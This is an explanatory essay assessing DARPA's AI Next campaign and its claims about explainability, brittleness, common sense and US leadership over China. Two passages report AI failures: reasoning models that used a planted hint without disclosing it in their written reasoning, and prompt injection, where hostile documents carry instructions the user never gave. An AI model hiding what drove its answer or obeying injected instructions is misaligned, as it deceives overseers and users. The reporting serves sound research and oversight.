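Martin Heinrich, a Democrat from New Mexico, asked in writing how the department was addressing ethics and safety. On safety, Highnam cited Assured Autonomy, whose researchers were combining mathematical proof, simulation and continuous checks to keep machines that learn within safe limits. In May he added that the guarantees would hold only within a defined range of conditions, though a wider range than a conventional control system could handle. On ethics, he sent Heinrich a link to a video of the colloquium panel.

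### China and the claim to lead

Shaheen asked what the strategy was to stop China from becoming the leader in AI by 2030. Michael Brown of the Defense Innovation Unit answered first, calling for more federal research, better education and a sense of national purpose like the one that followed Sputnik. He thought the United States still led but had "no time to waste". When Shaheen raised the theft of intellectual property, Shanahan said the government took it far more seriously than it had five years before. He also warned that there was not enough AI talent, and Shaheen replied that immigration should be part of the strategy. Highnam did not speak in this exchange.

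Walker had argued in writing that research around the world was largely focused on machine learning, while DARPA was also pursuing the third wave and had "taken the lead in pioneering research" on the next generation of algorithms. He added that America's mix of universities, government laboratories and companies could not be "found or replicated anywhere else in the world". He offered no evidence about Chinese research on reasoning or common sense. Two months later, he told reporters that nobody at DARPA yet knew what the third wave would look like. If so, it is difficult to see how anyone could have measured a lead in it.

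Porter's assessment in December 2018 had been more guarded. When Elise Stefanik asked whether the country was falling behind, Porter said it was "actually ahead" but "in danger of losing that leadership position". Asked how she could tell, she cited decades of steady public funding and academic talent. She said even the Chinese regarded that talent as an American, British and Canadian strength. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported only the warning and added "to China", which she had not said in that sentence. Porter was talking about the whole field and Highnam about its least developed part, so both statements can be true. Hers is more useful because she gave reasons. She also expected "many false starts" on the way to machines that reason as people do, a caution that Highnam left out of his statement.

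### Walker's own account, May 2019

Walker met reporters with Highnam on 1 May 2019, seven weeks after the hearing. He named AI and biotechnology as the two fields that most excited him. He said the third wave of AI was about people and machines becoming partners, and was "still very foundational work". When a reporter asked for an update on AI Next, he deferred to Highnam.

Highnam reported that DARPA had started ten AI-related programmes since the announcement and that its fast awards were approaching $50 million. He conceded that machine learning was not yet ready to work on its own where safety was critical. Walker prompted him to talk about AI Exploration and otherwise left him to discuss the campaign.

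Speaking to the Defense Writers Group about autonomous weapons, Walker repeated his view that people should make lethal decisions, but he considered it "an open question" whether the person had to be on board the vehicle. He also worried about testing, since the traditional method would mean running an autonomous system through "almost an infinite number" of test points. He described Assured Autonomy as DARPA's attempt to find another way.

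## How DARPA's claims have held up

By December 2026, more than seven years after Highnam's testimony, the main programmes that he and Walker had described were over. The programmes' results and the progress of AI elsewhere make it possible to check four of the agency's claims.

### Explanation and trust

Walker and Highnam claimed that people would trust AI systems to the right degree if the systems could explain their decisions.

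Besides better models and interfaces, Gunning and Aha wanted the Explainable AI programme to produce a psychological account of what makes an explanation work. Matt Turek, who ran the programme for its last couple of years, described one of its lessons in *The DARPA Perspective on AI and Autonomy at the DOD* (2024), an interview at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Users may trust a system too much after good early experiences with it, or too little after bad ones. Turek wondered whether trainers could plan a user's first encounters with a system to set the right level of trust. If such planning is necessary, explanations alone are not enough, because two soldiers who receive the same explanation may still trust the system differently.

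How researchers measure trust also matters. Suppose a system labels 100 images and gets 80 right. Without explanations, an analyst accepts 60 of the right labels and 10 of the wrong ones. With explanations, she accepts 76 of the right labels and 18 of the wrong ones. She trusts the system more and uses more of its correct labels, but she also accepts almost twice as many errors. Appropriate trust would have led her to accept more right labels and fewer wrong ones.

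User studies of explainable systems have often found this kind of over-reliance, where people accept a wrong answer even though the explanation should have made them doubt it. A fixed routine for reviewing the system's decisions can help. In one experiment, people who followed such a routine found more of an AI system's reasoning flaws than people without one, and more of the flaws they reported were real.

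Large language models, which learn from huge quantities of text and can answer questions on almost any subject, have since become able to give fluent reasons for their answers when asked. Gregory Allen, who interviewed Turek and had worked at the JAIC, objected that such a reason often "bears no resemblance to the actual cause" of the answer. Turek replied that people also make up explanations after the fact. The comparison is fair, but it doesn't answer the objection to Walker's claim, because he had promised systems that would explain their own rationale.

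Research on reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, has supported Allen's objection. In experiments published in 2025, researchers put a hint about the answer in a question. The models often used the hint without mentioning it in their written reasoning, so someone reading those steps would have learned something about the problem but not what had decided the answer.

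Turek separated three things that people had been calling explanation. Engineers want to see what a system is doing internally, users want a reason for a particular decision, and policymakers want an account of its whole pattern of decisions. He thought DARPA had advanced the research but that a lot of work remained. The programme's clearest success was probably in building a field. The idea of explainable AI predates it, but DARPA's money and attention brought many more researchers to the subject.

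### Brittleness

Highnam's case for AI Next rested on the claim that focused research could make brittle systems reliable enough for military use.

The best evidence for it comes from Assured Autonomy, the programme Walker had hoped would offer an alternative to endless testing. Its researchers extended formal methods, or mathematical proofs about software, to machine learning. According to Turek, they built a learning-based system for avoiding other aircraft and tested it in a real aeroplane. He said they could then make "assured statements around certain classes of machine learning algorithms".

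The phrase "certain classes" is an important limit. To prove that a machine is safe, engineers must specify what it can do, what may happen around it and what must never happen. This is easier for aircraft, whose movements obey well-understood physics, than for cars. Turek made a similar point about DARPA's separate air combat experiments, where a child is unlikely to run in front of the vehicle. The flight test therefore supports Highnam's claim for a well-defined task, but it is much weaker evidence for a robot on a crowded street.

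Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) addressed the harder problem of opponents who try to make a system fail. According to DARPA budget documents quoted in DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024), existing defences were weak because researchers built each one against a particular attack and tested it poorly. GARD was meant to produce a theory of why machine learning is vulnerable, defences against broad categories of attack, and tests that resembled real use.

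The tests are what it most visibly delivered. DARPA's *GARD*, the programme's web page, lists four products by teams from Google Research, IBM, the University of Chicago and two research contractors:

- Armory, a virtual testbed for evaluating defences;
- the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library for attacking and defending models;
- APRICOT, a set of images for studying physical patches that confuse object detectors;
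- a collection of deliberately simple defences on which researchers can practise.

Armory lets researchers run a defence against known attacks, change the scenario and see whether the result holds. It covers altered inputs, corrupted training data, and attempts to copy a model or extract information about its training data. DARPA (2021) acknowledged that Armory began outside the GARD programme as a platform for academics to share work. GARD then set out to turn it into a standard tool.

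By March 2024 DARPA had passed some of GARD's tools to the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, the successor to the JAIC. The Pentagon had requested $10 million for the programme in fiscal 2024 and nothing for 2025 because the work was ending. Turek called GARD's defences "state-of-the-art", which compares them with other defences, but he gave no figure for how often an attack would still succeed. He illustrated the problem with the stop sign and sticker that Highnam had shown the senators five years earlier.

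Nobody had solved the general problem by 2025. Researchers kept finding that defences which looked strong in published tests failed against an attacker who knew how they worked. The problem had also spread from images to text. A language model receives instructions and documents in the same form, so a hostile document can contain instructions that the user never gave. Turek said in 2024 that the guardrails on language models "break down pretty easily". DARPA has made brittleness easier to measure and, for some narrow tasks, easier to limit, but it has not achieved the success that Highnam's written statement called "essential" for using AI in the field.

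### Common sense without a third wave

DARPA predicted that machines would need a third wave of methods, beyond the machine learning of the time, to acquire common sense and reason in context.

MIT Technology Review's *The US military wants to teach AI some basic common sense* (2018) gave an example of the kind of question DARPA had in mind. A student puts one plant near a window and an identical one in a dark room. Will the plant near the window produce more oxygen, carbon dioxide or water? The magazine explained that a program needed some understanding of photosynthesis to answer reliably, and that feeding it lots of earlier questions would not be enough.

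Current language models answer such questions easily. They are first trained to predict the next word, or fragment of a word, in an enormous body of text. Turek described the theory behind this, the scaling hypothesis. It holds that a model has to form some picture of the world the text describes to predict the text better and better, so more data and larger models should produce more intelligence. Walker had called it "ultimately impossible" for training to cover every eventuality, but it did not have to, because models given enough varied examples could handle many cases they had never seen.

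A second supposed limit was overcome in the same way. IBM, which worked on DARPA's Machine Common Sense programme, wrote in IBM Research's *IBM, MIT and Harvard release "Common Sense AI" dataset at ICML 2021* (2021) that AI could outperform people at particular tasks but had to start learning from scratch for each new one. General-purpose models now take on new tasks from a written instruction. By late 2026 they had also proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades, and they often finished programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. According to EE World, Walker wanted to learn how machines could acquire "human-like communication and reasoning capabilities" when he launched AI Next. Companies achieved much of this by building larger second-wave systems.

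Machine Common Sense used infants as its model. DARPA (2022) reported that robots trained only in simulation had improved over a series of experiments. Another team assessed the programme's AI systems with methods from developmental psychology. In a typical infant experiment, psychologists show a baby a possible event and an impossible one, such as a ball that vanishes behind a screen, and measure which the baby watches for longer. David Moore, a psychologist who worked on the evaluation, later gave a talk he described as a post-mortem on the programme. According to USC Information Sciences Institute's *What Developmental Science brings to the creation of Artificial General Intelligence*, the team had built a set of controlled experiments, and the programme had highlighted weaknesses in current AI.

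These tests support one defence of DARPA's forecast, which is that language models learned from people's descriptions of the world and a baby does not need them. Human Centered's producers wrote about *Can AI Take Common Sense from a Baby?*, a podcast episode with Moore, that generative AI still could not generalise to new situations without words and without more training. High scores on written tests do not settle the matter, because researchers have seldom checked the standard tests of physical common sense against people or animals, and public questions can end up in a model's training data. But this defence covers only part of the forecast, since memorised test questions cannot explain the proof of a theorem that nobody had proved before.

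A better defence of DARPA's claims is that recent systems look a little like the hybrid that some advocates of a third wave wanted. Developers first train a reasoning model to predict the next word, then reward it for reaching correct answers, so that it learns to work through a problem at length, try alternatives and go back when it has made a mistake. For mathematics and programming, they can add a separate checker that accepts or rejects each attempt according to fixed rules. The combination uses search and logic, which are older than machine learning. In 2024, Turek expected something of the kind. He doubted that scaling alone would guarantee human-level intelligence, thought that better algorithms would be critical, and suggested combining language models with symbolic reasoning to repair software.

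Turek's version of the forecast has held up better than Walker's. Improved training methods and checking both mattered. But a checker cannot invent a proof, and the part of these systems that proposes ideas is a neural network trained on data. Rewarding that network for correct answers is also machine learning. DARPA was right about which abilities would be valuable, but mostly wrong to expect that they would have to come from methods other than machine learning.

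The agency has not withdrawn the forecast. In *Reimagining the future of artificial intelligence for national security*, written after language models had become famous, DARPA still wanted to push "beyond second-wave machine learning techniques" so that machines could become true partners. Turek was less certain, telling Allen that he had never in his career been so unsure which technical approach was right.

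### The lead over China

DARPA's witnesses claimed that the United States was ahead in AI research and could stay there.

Highnam promised in his written statement to push "critical frontiers ahead of our nation's adversaries". Michael Brown of the Defense Innovation Unit made the fuller argument at the Senate hearing. According to the Senate Armed Services Committee's transcript, he conceded that China probably had more patents and more start-up funding, but he thought American universities, specialised AI chips and long-term research, including DARPA's, outweighed these advantages. In his prepared statement, he also said that China was aiming for a domestic AI market of $22.3 billion by 2020 and $59.6 billion by 2025.

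In December 2026 the strongest publicly available models came from American companies. The best Chinese models were some months behind, although they led among open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The claim has held so far, but narrowly, and China's target date of 2030 is more than three years away. The comparison is also between commercial products, and a country with better models could still be slower to put them to military use.

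Walker's narrower warning, that China was behind in semiconductors but spending heavily to catch up, has held up. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and Chinese manufacturers still make far fewer such chips than Nvidia, the American market leader. The shortage limits how much computing power Chinese developers can use to train and run their models.

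DARPA can take only modest credit for the American position. Brown told the senators that American defence's share of the world's research and development had fallen from a third in the 1960s to 3.7 per cent. With about $400 million a year for AI, DARPA could not have held a national lead by itself. Highnam made a stronger point when he wrote about the country's combination of universities, laboratories and companies.

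### What AI Next cost and what it caused

DARPA says that it has invested more than $2 billion through AI Next since 2018, which is what it promised. The figure is plausible, since spending the $409 million requested for fiscal 2020 in each of five years would total $2.05 billion. It is still unclear how much of that was new money.

AI Next's successor is AI Forward, which DARPA began with two workshops for about 200 people in the summer of 2023. The White House requested $310 million for it in fiscal 2025. The emphasis moved to trustworthy systems, with research on theory, engineering and teamwork between people and machines. DARPA described the new initiative as "building on the success of AI Next", citing the amount invested and the number of programmes using AI. About 70 per cent of its programmes now benefit from the technology. That figure measures how widely AI has spread through the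 agency, which would probably have happened without a campaign, but not whether AI Next met its aims.

No public audit appears to have assessed what the $2 billion bought. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, has reported on related subjects but not on that question. In 2015, Inside Defense reported, GAO found that neither the Pentagon nor DARPA had defined policies for managing the transfer of new technology to users. In 2022, it reviewed the Pentagon's nine AI strategies and plans and found that they lacked full descriptions of resources, investments and risks. In 2026, it warned that the Pentagon's research and engineering office might be unable to oversee technology work effectively.

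A few results can be traced to DARPA with some confidence. It gave the JAIC algorithms from Media Forensics, the programme Walker had mentioned to the House subcommittee, for assessment and demonstration. GARD's tools went to the JAIC's successor, and Assured Autonomy produced its flight test. Highnam also told the senators that DARPA's earlier vehicle competitions had spurred the development of self-driving cars. That claim is reasonable, but the competitions took place long before AI Next.

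The advances that changed the field most came from outside DARPA. When Turek recounted the history of modern AI for Allen, he started with a 2012 breakthrough in image recognition, then described image generators and language models, and credited none of them to DARPA. By then the agency was using models from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, which provided access for its AI Cyber Challenge, a competition to find and repair software flaws automatically. The National Science Foundation says a more recent plan with DARPA would connect university researchers with "frontier-scale compute, models and expertise".

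In his 2018 written statement to the House subcommittee, Walker said DARPA was increasingly taking advantage of the commercial sector's creativity and pace, then adding its own components for military use. That description has held up better than his prediction about the third wave of AI.
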